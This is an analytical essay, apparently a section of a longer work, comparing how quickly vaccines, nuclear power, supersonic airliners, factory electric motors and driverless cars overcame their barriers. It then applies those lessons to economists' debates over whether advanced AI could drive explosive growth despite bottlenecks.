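Most of the Covid-19 vaccines required two doses, three or four weeks apart. The FDA wanted at least half of the participants to be followed for about two months after their last dose, because most serious side effects of vaccines appear within weeks. For Pfizer's vaccine, the doses and follow-up would have taken about twelve weeks even if every volunteer had joined on the first day. Pfizer applied less than seventeen weeks after starting Phase 3, so more money could have saved it five weeks at most. A regulator could have accepted a shorter follow-up, but it would then have had less data on side effects that appear later.

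Funding didn't guarantee that a vaccine would work. The German company CureVac also used mRNA and had public funding, but in June 2021 its vaccine turned out to be only about 47% effective. Merck gave up on both of its candidates in January 2021.

Manufacturing and distribution lagged behind authorisation. Operation Warp Speed aimed to produce 300 million doses, with the first available by January 2021, and the defence secretary had promised a vaccine "at scale" by the end of 2020. By 31 January, according to GAO, companies had released 63.7 million doses. Factories were short of space and trained staff, and one factory waited 4 to 12 weeks for supplies that used to arrive within a week. Samant had correctly identified this bottleneck, though he was wrong to call the task insurmountable.

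The forecasts about distribution were better than those about science. In August 2020 Edney, Wingrove and Langreth (2020), in *Experts share a clearer timeline of when most Americans will get COVID-19 vaccine*, correctly reported that even if regulators cleared a vaccine in November, most Americans would have to wait until spring or summer. The global forecasts were too pessimistic. McDonnell and colleagues thought it would take until late 2021 or early 2022 to make enough doses for the world's 50 million medical staff, but by early February 2021 people had received about 100 million doses. Those doses went mainly to rich countries. At the end of 2021 fewer than one in ten people in low-income countries had received even one dose. How fast Covid-19 vaccines arrived therefore depends on whether "arrived" means the first authorisation or a dose in a poor country.

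### The HIV vaccine

In April 1984 Margaret Heckler, the US health secretary, said she hoped to have an HIV vaccine "ready for testing in about two years", according to History of Vaccines. She spoke only of testing, though people often remember her statement as a promise of a finished vaccine. The first American trial began in 1987, only about a year later than she had hoped.

In the spring of 2020, The Nation's *How Long Will It Take Until There’s a Vaccine?* set Heckler's 1984 remark about an HIV vaccine beside Fauci's forecast for a Covid-19 vaccine. The comparison turns the proves-too-much objection against an optimist, since trusting an official's confidence would have misled people in 1984. But the two viruses differ in a way that people could already see in 2020. Most people who catch Covid-19 recover, so the immune system can evidently defeat the virus, and a vaccine only has to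 prepare it in advance. Almost nobody clears HIV without treatment. When McDonnell and colleagues asked experts to rate the difficulty of a Covid-19 vaccine from 1 to 10, the average was 3.5, and most of the experts thought an HIV vaccine would be much harder. Thompson had also expected Covid-19 to be easier, because the new virus didn't seem to mutate much and belonged to a familiar family of respiratory viruses.

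HIV mutates so fast that antibodies against one strain don't work against the next, and its coat of sugar molecules, which resemble those on human cells, helps it evade the immune system. Hindustan Times' *Train the cell, then deploy* lists the large HIV vaccine trials. Merck's vaccine was stopped in 2007 because it seemed to raise the risk of infection in some men. A combination tested in Thailand cut infections by 31%, too little to be worth selling, and a version adapted for South Africa had no effect. Two more vaccines failed, in 2021 and 2023.

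As of July 2026, every candidate in AVAC's *HIV Vaccine Clinical Trials Pipeline* (2026) was in Phase 1. Many are meant to produce *broadly neutralising antibodies*, which attack parts of the virus that stay the same when it mutates. Few people with HIV make such antibodies, and usually only after years of infection, so researchers are trying to guide the immune system towards making them with a series of different injections. In a monkey study published in mid-2026, fewer than half the animals showed any antibody response and only one reached a protective level. The researchers still called it a huge success, because no vaccine had done this before in animals with ordinary immune systems.

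mRNA has not removed the difficulty. EATG's *Dual studies reveal early successes for mRNA HIV vaccine strategies* describes a Phase 1 trial in which an mRNA vaccine produced neutralising antibodies in most recipients, which is progress but a long way from protection against the many strains in circulation. A company can now make a new HIV candidate in weeks, but nobody yet knows which sequence of candidates to make.

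Lack of money only partly explains the slow progress on an HIV vaccine. Funders spent roughly $800 million a year on HIV vaccine research during the 2010s, and sixteen years at that rate would equal Operation Warp Speed's $13 billion. Recent cuts have slowed the work. Daily Maverick's *The amazing people driving a ‘truly South African’ HIV vaccine study* (2026) reports that the loss of American funding delayed one trial and forced its organisers to shrink it to about 20 participants. But even with more money, HIV researchers would have to do some of their work in sequence. A company can build a factory before it knows the result of a trial, since the factory will be useful if the vaccine works, but researchers can't properly design the second injection in a series until they have seen what the first one does.

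RSV vaccines faced both kinds of barrier, one after the other. Researchers had been trying to make one for about fifty years when Graham's group found the right shape for the protein in 2013. Before then, more factories or larger trials would have done little good, because nobody knew what to put in the vaccine. The first RSV vaccines won American approval in 2023. Developers spent most of those ten years going through the usual stages at the usual pace, and a government that treated the work as urgent could probably have shortened them a great deal.

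## Barriers that held or caused long delays

People who cite the Covid-19 vaccines against sceptics of rapid technological change seldom mention that there is still no HIV vaccine. They also leave out nuclear electricity, supersonic airliners, electric motors in factories and driverless cars, all of which took much longer than their promoters expected or never became what was promised.

These technologies disappointed people in different ways. A technology is *blocked* if a physical limit, a missing component or a rule still prevents people from using it. It is *late* if people adopt it long after its promoters expected. It is *unprofitable* if it works and is legal, but customers won't pay what it costs. A technology can be unprofitable in one country and blocked in another.

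### Nuclear electricity

In September 1954 Lewis Strauss, chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, told a meeting of science writers that their children would enjoy "electrical energy too cheap to meter". Defenders of the nuclear industry later argued that he meant fusion, which was still a secret programme. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Too Cheap to Meter*, by the agency's historian Thomas Wellock, finds no evidence for this in Strauss's papers. When radio reporters asked Strauss about commercial power from "atomic piles" (fission reactors) days after the speech, he repeated the forecast and said the day might be close at hand. A year later he called fusion a very long-range prospect.

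The electricity industry objected immediately. The president of Cleveland Electric Illuminating called the phrase "a myth" because fuel made up only a small part of a customer's bill. If fuel is a fifth of the bill, free fuel lowers the bill by only a fifth, because the customer still pays for the power station and the wires. Those other costs are a *bottleneck*, a barrier in one part of a process that limits the whole however much the other parts improve.

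The science reporter William Laurence heard the speech and predicted that within a decade nuclear fuel would be so cheap that only hydroelectric power could compete. He was roughly right about the fuel, which now costs American reactors less than a cent for each kilowatt-hour. But reactors turned out to be very expensive to build. The two newest in the United States, at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, started up in 2023 and 2024, about seven years late. They cost about $35 billion, against an original estimate of $14 billion, and can produce about 2.2 million kilowatts, so each kilowatt of capacity cost about $16,000. Running 90% of the time, a kilowatt of capacity produces about 7,900 kilowatt-hours a year. If the owners pay 8% a year in interest and repayments, then

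building cost per kilowatt-hour = 0.08 × $16,000 ÷ 7,900 ≈ $0.16.

That is more than twenty times the cost of the fuel, and several times the usual wholesale price of electricity in the United States.

People disagree about how much of this cost is due to regulation. In 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down, and regulators then ordered changes to plants that were already half built. The resulting delays were especially expensive because interest rates soon rose above 10%. But construction costs had been rising before the accident, and utilities had started cancelling orders in the mid-1970s, when demand for electricity stopped growing as fast as they had expected. Regulation also can't explain everything that went wrong at Vogtle, where the builders started work before they had finished the detailed design.

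France shows that a rich country could build reactors quickly. Its government committed to nuclear power in 1974, and the state-owned utility built dozens of reactors to a few standard designs. Nuclear power's share of French electricity rose from under a tenth to about three quarters by 1990. Yet France's newest reactor, at Flamanville, took 17 years to build and cost about four times its original budget. A country that has overcome a barrier can evidently run into it again if its engineers retire and it changes its reactor design.

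Nuclear power's share of the world's energy has fallen from a little over 6% around 2000 to about 4%, by the most common way of counting. Nuclear plants produced about 17% of the world's electricity in the mid-1990s and about 9% in 2024, even though they generated a record amount that year. The Gradient's *Why transformative artificial intelligence is really, really hard to achieve*, an essay that uses nuclear power as an example of social and political barriers, understates this decline by saying that nuclear's share of the world's energy has stagnated since the 1990s.

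Nuclear power has not failed, but it has fallen short of what Strauss promised. In most countries, new reactors are unprofitable without state support. Germany closed its last three reactors in 2023, and its law prohibits new ones.

### Supersonic airliners

Britain and France agreed in 1962 to build Concorde, an airliner that would fly at twice the speed of sound. Within a few years airlines had taken options on more than seventy, and American officials expected to sell several hundred of a larger American model. Congress stopped paying for the American project in 1971. The manufacturers built twenty Concordes, including prototypes. Only fourteen entered service, all with the British and French national airlines. Concorde's last passenger flight was in 2003.

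Fuel was a large part of the problem. For each ton of aircraft, the fuel burned per mile is proportional to

engine's fuel use per pound of thrust ÷ (lift-to-drag ratio × speed).

The lift-to-drag ratio is the weight that one pound of thrust can hold up in level flight. It is about 17 pounds for a Boeing 747 but was only about 7 for Concorde at full speed, because shock waves add drag. Concorde's engines also burned about 1.9 times as much fuel per hour for each pound of thrust. It flew about 2.4 times as fast, so it burned fuel for less time on each trip, but this made up for only part of the difference:

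1.9 × (17 ÷ 7) ÷ 2.4 ≈ 1.9.

Concorde therefore burned nearly twice as much fuel per mile for each ton of aircraft. It also weighed about 1.85 tons per seat at take-off, with 100 seats, compared with about 0.95 tons per seat for an early 747 with 400. Together, these differences meant that Concorde used nearly four times as much fuel per passenger.

British Airways eventually made an operating profit on Concorde by charging more than a first-class fare. But the British and French governments had paid for the plane's development, which cost over £1 billion in the money of the time, and they never got it back.

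The other barrier was the 1973 ban by the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) on civil supersonic flight over American land. An aircraft flying faster than sound drags a shock wave along the ground, which people hear as a *sonic boom*. In 1964 the FAA subjected Oklahoma City to about eight booms a day for six months, and about a quarter of the residents said they could not learn to live with them. According to the law firm Greenberg Traurig, the FAA imposed the ban to protect people and property, and acknowledged that the rule might change.

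The Gradient's essay says that the United States bans commercial supersonic flight in its airspace, but Concorde flew to New York for decades by slowing down before it reached the coast. The ocean routes have always been open, so the ban can't be the whole reason no airline has flown supersonic passengers since 2003. Pan Am and TWA gave up their options on Concorde in January 1973, shortly before the FAA adopted the ban, though they knew it was coming because the agency had proposed it in 1970.

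The ban and the development cost made each other worse. If £1.1 billion of development is spread over fourteen aircraft, each has to earn back nearly £80 million, compared with £5.5 million if it is spread over two hundred. A ban that closes the routes between New York and California leaves fewer buyers to share that cost.

The American government is now trying to remove the ban. An executive order of June 2025 gave the FAA 180 days to repeal it, according to a summary by PolicyRisk (2025). The FAA published its proposal on 2 July 2026, about seven months after that deadline (DLA Piper, *Proposed FAA rule would allow civil supersonic flight over the United States*, 2026). The proposal would allow supersonic flights if their boom adds no more than 0.11 pounds per square foot of pressure at the ground, about an eighteenth of Concorde's boom (Holland & Knight, 2026). The ban was still in force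 in late August, according to an update from DLA Piper (2026). The FAA hopes to finish this rule and a second one on noise by mid-2027.

Even then, airlines may not be able to fly very fast over land. The proposal relies largely on a technique called *Mach cutoff*. Sound travels faster in warm air, so a boom from high altitude bends upwards as it descends, and at a low enough speed it never reaches the ground. The speed of sound grows with the square root of the absolute temperature, which is typically about 288 kelvin at ground level and 216 at cruising height. In still air, the fastest an aircraft can fly without an audible boom is therefore about

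√(288 ÷ 216) ≈ 1.15

times the speed of sound at its own height. An ordinary airliner flies at about 0.85, so Mach cutoff makes a flight about a third faster, while Concorde was more than twice as fast. To go faster, manufacturers will need aircraft shaped to soften the boom, which NASA is testing with an experimental aircraft called the X-59.

A US rule has blocked overland supersonic travel for more than fifty years. Supersonic flights over the sea have been legal but unprofitable, and changing the rule would not by itself make supersonic travel profitable.

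### Electric motors in factories

Electric motors took decades to spread through American factories, although their advantages were clear early on. Nobody made a famous failed prediction about them. The BBC's *Why didn't electricity immediately change manufacturing?* recounts that Thomas Edison built power stations in New York and London in the early 1880s, and that motors were driving factory machines soon afterwards. Yet the economic historian David (1990), in *The Dynamo and the Computer*, found that in 1899 motors still supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories. Only 3% of American homes had electric light. Motors took about two more decades to supply half of factory power. Devine (1983) puts their share at about 78% in 1929, 45 years after a factory first used one.

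Productivity took just as long to respond. *Historical Reflections on the Future of the ICT Revolution* (David and Wright, 1999) reports that the amount American manufacturers produced with a given amount of labour and capital grew by less than 1% a year for some three decades, then by more than 5% a year after 1919. Those rates compound to less than 35% over thirty years and more than 60% over ten, so manufacturers gained more in the 1920s than in the previous thirty years.

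The delay came largely from factory design. In a steam-powered factory, one big engine turned a long steel shaft, and belts ran from the shaft to the machines. Long shafts wasted power, so owners stacked the machines on several floors close to the engine. According to the History News Network, the belts all ran at the same speed. The whole shaft had to turn even if only one machine needed power.

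Many early adopters replaced the steam engine with a large electric motor and kept the shaft, which saved some fuel but changed little else. The big gains came when engineers gave each machine its own motor. Without the shafts and belts, a factory could be a light, single-story building, with the machines arranged in the order materials passed through them. Workers could also stop one machine for repairs while the rest kept going.

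An owner who understood all this might still have been right to wait. Suppose a steam factory costs $100 a day to run and an electric one $80, and that building either costs the equivalent of $30 a day. Someone starting from nothing would pay $130 a day for steam or $110 for electricity, and would choose electricity. But someone who already has a steam factory has to pay for that building either way, so the choice is between $100 a day to keep running it and $110 to replace it. That owner should keep the old factory until it wears out or electricity becomes cheap enough to justify replacing it. David gave the usefulness of existing plants as a main reason for the slow change.

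Electricity got cheaper as power companies built larger stations, so factories spent some of the forty years waiting for lower prices. The delay is also shorter if it is counted from the time when most factories could buy cheap power rather than from the first factory motor.

David told this story in 1990 to explain why computers had not yet raised productivity. He thought the benefits might still come once firms reorganised around the computers. His account also counters the assumption that a technology has overcome its barriers once it works. By 1890 the electric motor worked, was legal and was on sale, but it was still about thirty years away from transforming manufacturing.

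### Driverless cars

In his 1940 book *Magic Motorways*, the designer Norman Bel Geddes expected cars to drive themselves by 1960. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023) lists his forecast first among 31 predictions about driverless cars. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders judged 27 of them overoptimistic, and the dates for the other four had not yet arrived. The list is part of a larger argument that advanced AI has to get through ten stages and will probably not do so by 2043.

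The Gradient's essay describes these as predictions by industry insiders since 1960. Most came from companies, but the list also includes the New York Times, a 1973 survey of AI experts, a Stanford committee and the economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon. Between 2012 and 2022, the predicted timelines became much shorter. Of the 22 failed predictions from those years, 12 gave a date no more than three years away.

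The record is bad, but the 27 failed predictions were not all independent. Seven came from Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, who kept moving the date back. Most of the rest came from companies that were watching the same demonstrations and competing for the same investors.

The grading was also strict, because Allyn-Feuer and Sanders took some of the forecasts to mean that driverless cars would be widespread or on sale. They acknowledged that a few might count as true if pilot taxi services were enough. For example, in 2014 a director of what is now Waymo, a sister company of Google, gave a date between 2017 and 2020. Waymo opened a driverless taxi service to the public near Phoenix in October 2020, so the forecast was wrong about widespread use but narrowly right about the first public service. Two of the four predictions that were still open, Tesla's for 2023 and Jaguar Land Rover's for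 2024, have since failed by the strict standard.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders gave two main reasons for the delay. Driving has a *long tail* of unusual situations, such as a mattress on the road or a policeman waving traffic through a red light. Each is rare, but a car encounters some of them every day, so a car that handles ordinary traffic well may still be far from safe. Learning to deal with them is also slow. AlphaZero, which taught itself chess and Go, could play 44 million games in nine hours because each game ran on a computer. Simulated driving helps, but it is limited by what its designers know about real roads, so companies also have to drive real cars.

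Proving that the cars are safe takes a long time too. About 1.25 people die for every 100 million miles that Americans drive. To show with 95% confidence that a driverless fleet has a lower death rate, its operator would need a run without any deaths of about

3.0 ÷ 1.25 × 100 million = 240 million miles,

where 3.0 is the average number of deaths at which there would be only a 5% chance of seeing none. A hundred cars averaging 25 miles an hour day and night would need about eleven years. A bigger fleet needs less time, but a company can't responsibly send out a big fleet until it has some evidence that the cars are safe.

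By 2023 many investors had given up on driverless cars. Uber and Lyft had sold their projects, and Ford and Volkswagen had closed Argo AI, which they owned together. That October, General Motors' subsidiary Cruise lost its California permit after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian. General Motors stopped funding Cruise's taxi service a year later, having spent more than $10 billion on the company.

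Waymo kept going, and by the end of October 2026 it was operating in 15 American cities and planned to add 15 more (Hong 2026, *Waymo’s backers valued it at $126 billion*). It gave 15 million rides in 2025, more than three times as many as in 2024. In China, Baidu was giving about 250,000 driverless rides a week by late 2025. These services are still small beside Uber, whose customers take more than ten billion trips a year, counting deliveries.

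Waymo's safety figures are good, though most come from the company itself. Waymo says its cars had driven 270 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. Compared with human drivers in the same five metropolitan areas, it counted 82% fewer injury crashes and 95% fewer crashes that caused a serious injury or death. Quartz (2026) reports that the research behind such figures has been peer-reviewed, but also that the cars drive only on city roads that Waymo has mapped in advance. The figures are therefore strong evidence about injuries on those roads, but little evidence about safety on country roads or in snow. Deaths are so rare that even 270 million miles gives only a rough estimate of the death rate.

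The data Waymo must give California's regulator are less flattering. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, found that Waymo gave 4.08 million rides in the state from July through September 2026, 3% fewer than in the previous quarter, although September was its best month so far. Waymo had kept its cars off freeways for more than two months, until the end of July. Its remote staff helped stopped cars 161,824 times in the quarter, or about four times per hundred rides. The cars drove 47.9% of their miles without a passenger.

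Miles driven without passengers cost money. Waymo doesn't publish its profits, but it accounts for much of the business in Alphabet's "Other Bets" division, which lost $2.05 billion on revenue of $372 million in the third quarter of 2026, according to Hong. Some of that loss belongs to other projects, and a company expanding into new cities would lose money even if its older markets were profitable. Driverless taxis arrived decades later than early forecasts predicted, and it isn't yet clear that they can cover their costs.

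### What a late arrival counts against

A critic who told Bel Geddes in 1940 that cars would never drive themselves would have been wrong, but one who said only that it would not happen by 1960 would have been right, since Waymo's driverless cars arrived sixty years after that date.

Each further technology that arrives decades late also makes slow arrival look more normal. Factory electrification arrived decades late, so citing it as a barrier that fell weakens the argument that a new technology will change the economy within a few years.

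Unprofitable technologies also refute claims of impossibility. Concorde showed that an airliner could cross the Atlantic at twice the speed of sound, even though the large market some had predicted for it never developed. Such cases mainly support critics who argue from cost, and their conclusion may no longer hold if prices change. A technology blocked by regulation supports critics who argue from rules, but it is weak evidence about the technology itself. For example, if the FAA lifts its 1973 ban on civil supersonic flight over land in 2027, the rules will have changed but the physics will not.

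A long delay also doesn't show how much longer it will last. In 2023 Allyn-Feuer and Sanders pointed out that Waymo had been trying for 14 years without matching human drivers, and thought it "not obvious" that AI drivers would match humans in both quality and cost by 2043, though they added in a footnote that commercial success within the decade would not surprise them. Three years later, Waymo had good evidence that its cars injured fewer people than human drivers did on the roads where it operated, but not that they cost less.

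The reply "they said that last time" was right against every premature prediction of driverless cars, but it could not be used to predict when the cars would arrive. The same was true of the reply when it was made to forecasts about the end of optical lithography.

A change that arrives late can still be rapid once it comes. American factories took about 35 years to get half their power from electric motors, but less than ten more to get over three quarters. In 1890, a critic could have pointed to the old factories and correctly argued that motors would not transform manufacturing that decade. The same argument in 1919 would have come just before the country's fastest decade of manufacturing productivity growth up to that time.

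## Economic growth, bottlenecks and the Industrial Revolution

American manufacturers gained little from electric motors until they replaced their factory buildings. Many economists expect similar bottlenecks to hold back the gains from advanced AI across the whole economy. They argue that output depends on many tasks that can't easily replace one another, so even if a machine does some of them extremely well, the rest still limit growth. People who expect much faster growth reply that this reasoning would have ruled out the Industrial Revolution. That reply works against the claim that bottlenecks stop growth from ever speeding up, but not against the claim that they delay it, because British growth took more than half a century to pick up after the first spinning machines.

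### The Baumol effect

In the 1960s the economists William Baumol and William Bowen studied the finances of orchestras and theatres. A string quartet still needs four players and half an hour to perform a piece, as it did in Beethoven's day, while a factory worker now makes many times as much in the same time. But the quartet has to pay its players enough to keep them from taking other jobs, so concerts become more expensive relative to manufactured goods. This *Baumol effect*, or cost disease, shifts spending towards the goods and services whose productivity grows most slowly.

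Benjamin Jones, an economist who reviewed researcher Tom Davidson's 2021 report on AI and growth, gives farming as an example. In 2018 an Illinois farmer with a single combine harvested 3.5 million pounds of corn in 12 hours. But farming has fallen from about half of American output to a couple of per cent, so even a huge improvement in harvesting now hardly affects the total. Charles Jones makes a similar point about computers in *AI and Our Economic Future*. Desktop computers have 100 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s, but nobody is 100 million times as productive.

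Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones built this effect into a model of AI. In a passage that The Gradient quotes, they say that growth may depend on "what is essential and yet hard to improve". They applied this to both research and ordinary production, since an AI that generates ideas instantly may still have to wait for an experiment. They also found that growth could explode if AI automated everything.

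The Baumol effect limits measured growth more than it limits change. The economist Dominic Coey (2025) argues that a fast-improving sector's share of spending falls because its output becomes so abundant that the price collapses. A country can therefore change greatly even when its growth figures are modest.

### A calculation with two sectors

Suppose an economy has two equally important sectors, which produce quantities A and B. The *elasticity of substitution* measures how easily people can replace one with the other. If it is 0.5, which means that replacement is hard, total output is

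Y = 1 ÷ (0.5/A + 0.5/B).

Both sectors start at 1, so Y is also 1. The table shows what happens when A improves and B stays the same.

| A | Total output Y | Share of spending that goes to A's sector |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 50% |
| 2 | 1.33 | 33% |
| 10 | 1.82 | 9% |
| 100 | 1.98 | 1% |
| Unlimited | 2.00 | 0% |

Making one sector a hundred times as productive nearly doubles output, but no further improvement in that sector will fully double it. The last column shows the Baumol effect, in which the improved sector's share of people's budgets shrinks to almost nothing.

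The limit of 2 depends on two assumptions. One is that nobody changes jobs. If all the workers in the first sector could move to the second and do equally well there, B would double and the limit would be 4. The other assumption is the elasticity. If s is the share of spending on the tasks that improve, and σ is the elasticity, unlimited improvement multiplies output by

(1 ÷ (1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ)).

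| Elasticity | Half the economy improves without limit | Nine tenths improves without limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.3 times | 2.7 times |
| 0.5 | 2 times | 10 times |
| 0.67 | 4 times | 100 times |
| 0.75 | 8 times | 1,000 times |
| 1 or more | no limit | no limit |

Davidson and his reviewer, Jones, reached different answers for this reason. Jones said that if AI became infinitely productive at half of all tasks, income per person would rise by only 50%. Davidson, using an elasticity of two thirds, replied that output would quadruple. By the formula above, Jones's figure corresponds to an elasticity of about 0.37. Both accepted that the gain has a limit, but this modest difference in elasticity raises it from the equivalent of a good decade of growth to an increase large enough to transform the economy.

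### Cotton spinning around 1770

Someone in 1770 could have applied the same formula to cotton. Richard Arkwright patented his water-powered spinning frame in 1769, and James Hargreaves patented the spinning jenny in 1770. A sceptic could have said that Britain also needed weaving, ploughing, building and carting, which no spinning machine would speed up. If spinning of all kinds took 5% of spending, then at an elasticity of 0.5 even free and unlimited yarn would have made the country only about 5% richer. Britain later became many times richer, so the objector concludes that something must be wrong with the reasoning.

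A sceptic who expected bottlenecks to limit the gains from faster spinning would have been right. By a widely used estimate, Indian hand spinners needed about 50,000 hours to spin 100 pounds of fine cotton, and powered machines in the 1790s needed about 300. But yarn still had to be woven by hand, so the supply of cheap yarn created work for many more weavers. Edmund Cartwright patented a power loom in 1785, but it worked badly, and Britain had only about 2,400 power looms in 1813. It had about 100,000 by 1833, more than sixty years after Arkwright's spinning patent. In the meantime, inventors removed other bottlenecks. Eli Whitney's gin of 1793 cleaned raw cotton quickly, and chemists cut bleaching time from months to days.

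The formula would have misled the sceptic about the cotton industry as a whole. In the two-sector calculation, the improving sector's share of spending shrinks, but the economic historian Nicholas Crafts estimates that cotton's share of the value added by British industry rose from about 3% in 1770 to over a fifth in 1831. Cheap cotton replaced wool and linen, and foreign customers bought much of it. Cotton and wool can replace each other fairly easily, unlike food and housing, so an elasticity of 0.5 would have been too low for them. The Baumol effect did eventually apply to cotton, which is now a tiny part of the British economy.

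The formula also has a fixed list of sectors, and much of the growth in the century after 1770 came from industries that did not yet exist, such as railways and telegraphy. An economist can treat a railway as a better way of doing an old task, carrying goods. But the sceptic in 1770 would still have had to guess how much the old tasks could improve, which the formula does not predict.

Land was probably a more important bottleneck than any step in making cloth. Before 1600, English wages rose mainly when the population fell, as after the Black Death, because each worker then had more land. *Explosive growth from substitution*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a 2025 study by the economists Paul Bouscasse, Emi Nakamura and Jón Steinsson. In their data, population, wages and capital all grew quickly from about 1750, which would have made land far scarcer if the economy had still depended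 on it as much. The post attributes much of the Industrial Revolution's growth to this reduced dependence on land, a change that a calculation with fixed weights can't show.

### How long the acceleration took

Even so, growth accelerated gradually. The first two rows of the next table are based on estimates by Crafts and another economic historian, Knick Harley. The third is a rounded figure from later work, and the last is for the United States, which was overtaking Britain by then.

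| Period | Growth in output per person, per year | Time to double at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| Britain, 1760–1800 | about 0.2% | 350 years |
| Britain, 1800–1830 | about 0.5% | 140 years |
| Britain, 1830–1870 | a little over 1% | 60 years |
| United States since about 1870 | about 2% | 35 years |

Britain's total output grew faster than this, by about 2% a year after 1800, because the population was also rising. Growth in output per person didn't reach 1% a year until six decades after Arkwright's patent, and took a century to reach 2%. Other evidence supports these dates. The economist Thomas Philippon, whom the Foundation for American Innovation quotes, looked for sudden changes in the growth of British income between 1600 and 1914. He found one between 1650 and 1700 and another around 1830, but none in the decades when the spinning machines appeared. The economic historian Brad DeLong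 says in Conversations with Tyler's *Brad DeLong on Intellectual and Technical Progress* that growth was far below 2% a year even in the classic British Industrial Revolution, and reached that rate only with electricity and the other inventions of the late nineteenth century. He adds that in the 1870s John Stuart Mill still had some reason to think that workers' real wages had not risen since 1800.

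The Industrial Revolution is a good test case for the argument that bottlenecks delay growth, and it supports that argument. A critic in 1770 would have been right to say that spinning machines would do little for national income until inventors had dealt with many other tasks, and that this would take decades. The "proves too much" objection does defeat the stronger claim that growth could never speed up because machines would always leave some tasks undone, since growth later did speed up.

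Tyler Cowen, an economist who expects AI to raise growth only a little, gave much the same answer on the Dwarkesh Podcast. Dwarkesh Patel asked what he would say to a farmer in 2000 BC who heard that growth would one day reach 2% a year and started talking about bottlenecks. Cowen said he would agree with the farmer and tell him it was going to take a long time, which was true, since growth took nearly four thousand years to reach that rate.

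### Whether one acceleration makes another likely

Davidson's report for the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (2021), concludes that economics gives no good reason to dismiss *explosive growth*, meaning growth of the world economy by about 30% a year. One of his arguments is that the world economy's growth rate has already risen tenfold, from about 0.3% a year to about 3%, so another tenfold rise is not absurd.

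Jones replied with his own proves-too-much objection. The ratio of modern to ancient growth depends on the ancient rate chosen. If growth was once 0.03%, it has risen a hundredfold. If it was once zero, it has risen by an infinite factor, yet nobody would conclude that infinite growth is likely. He thought it safer to say that growth has historically risen by about three percentage points, far less than thirty. The economic historian Joel Mokyr (2018) describes growth as slow, intermittent and reversible for about 97% of recorded history, so a low starting rate is easy to find.

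Davidson answered by imagining two economists in 1600. One says that growth has already risen from 0.03% to 0.3%, so it might rise tenfold again. The other replies that growth has risen by only about 0.3 points, and that 3% would be crazy, since the economy would double every 25 years. The first economist turned out to be right. Davidson also proposed counting only growth rates that lasted while the economy doubled several times, which rules out starting from zero. He said this did not prove that 30% growth was possible, and that he meant it only as a reply to people who dismiss the idea because it sounds crazy. The example is fair for that purpose, but world growth did not reach 3% until more than two centuries after the economists would have died, so the example provides little evidence about a forecast for this century.

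Historical support for a further acceleration also depends on how growth sped up in the past. *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity* compares the view that growth has accelerated more or less steadily for thousands of years with the view that it stepped up once, in the centuries around the Industrial Revolution. A steady acceleration would provide a trend to extrapolate, which a single increase would not. Choosing between these views requires estimates of ancient output, and Jones notes that even the data from just before the nineteenth century are poor.

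Optimists also cite East Asia. China grew by nearly 10% a year for about three decades after 1978, and Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Hong Kong and Singapore each had long periods of growth at 8% or more. But these countries were catching up. They could buy machines and copy methods that richer countries had already developed, whereas a country at the frontier has to invent them. Jones made the same distinction when Davidson suggested that AI might let everyone live like today's rich. East Asia's growth is therefore little evidence of how fast anyone can invent. It is relevant, though, to another of Jones's arguments, that very fast growth would require new equipment everywhere and would ruin the owners of the old equipment, who would resist. East Asian societies rebuilt their factories and cities fast enough to double output every seven or eight years. At 30% growth a year, output would double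 every 2.6 years, a pace no country has sustained.

Growth of 30% a year would make people about 700 times richer in 25 years. Jones, who rounds this up to 1,000, finds that hard to imagine. He and Davidson moved closer during their exchange. Jones said in his second reply that such growth seemed more plausible for a limited period, such as a decade, and Davidson agreed that the idea becomes less plausible the longer the growth is supposed to last.

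### Clancy and Besiroglu

In *The Great Inflection?* (2023), the economist Matt Clancy and Tamay Besiroglu, then a researcher at MIT and the research group Epoch, debated how AI that could do most or all of the tasks people do would affect growth. They asked whether growth would be at least ten times its rate of the past century for a decade or more. Besiroglu initially put the chance at 65%, and Clancy put it at 10% to 20%.

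Clancy's main evidence was that American growth stayed near 2% a year even as electricity, industrial chemistry and computers each transformed the material world. He explained this with a simplified version of the model by Aghion and the two Joneses. In it, inventing things takes many tasks, all of them necessary, and each takes 1% more work every year because ideas become harder to find, as they did for computer chips. If machines take over 1% of the tasks each year and the displaced workers move to the remaining tasks, each of those has 1% more workers. The two effects cancel out, so growth stays at 2% for as long as automation keeps that pace. Growth explodes only if automation becomes much faster or reaches every task.

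Besiroglu accepted most of this but thought automation would become much faster. Earlier machines each took over a small part of production, and engineers had to design each one. A single AI system might learn many jobs at once, and companies can expand the supply of computing power by spending more. He said that the computing power used to train AI had doubled every six months for a decade and had risen 100-million-fold, though doubling at that rate gives only about a millionfold increase. Clancy noted that the increase had not yet raised economic growth.

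Besiroglu also claimed that automation could raise output by a factor of ten to a hundred even if AI could never do a quarter of all tasks. This is compatible with the bottleneck argument, because the remaining tasks can limit output to a level far above today's. If every worker moves into those tasks, the limit is about 7 times the present level at an elasticity of 0.3, 16 times at 0.5 and 64 times at two thirds. Whether the rise counts as explosive growth depends on the speed of automation. A sixteenfold rise works out at 32% a year over ten years, less than 6% over fifty, and less than 3% over a century.

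For that reason Clancy spent most of his reply on speed. He expected "a billion little bottlenecks" to keep slowing AI down. Robots might be hard to build, and an AI might have to learn many jobs at the pace of a human apprentice, because nobody has written down how to do them. Crops take a season to grow. Doctors, lawyers and plumbers need licences. Some of the extra intelligence would go into competing efforts that cancel each other out, such as advertising campaigns for rival products. He thought that no single bottleneck would be enough to prevent explosive growth, but that together they would.

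Besiroglu responded to some of the proposed bottlenecks in detail. He argued that a richer economy could launch dozens of rocket designs at once instead of launching one, learning from the explosion and building the next. He would take a shortage of some material seriously only if the economy needed it, nobody could find a substitute, and producers could not increase the supply about tenfold. Clancy correctly called many of these answers speculative, but his own prediction that the bottlenecks would together be enough to hold back growth was speculative too. By the end, Besiroglu had changed his estimate from 65% to a range of 25% to 75%.

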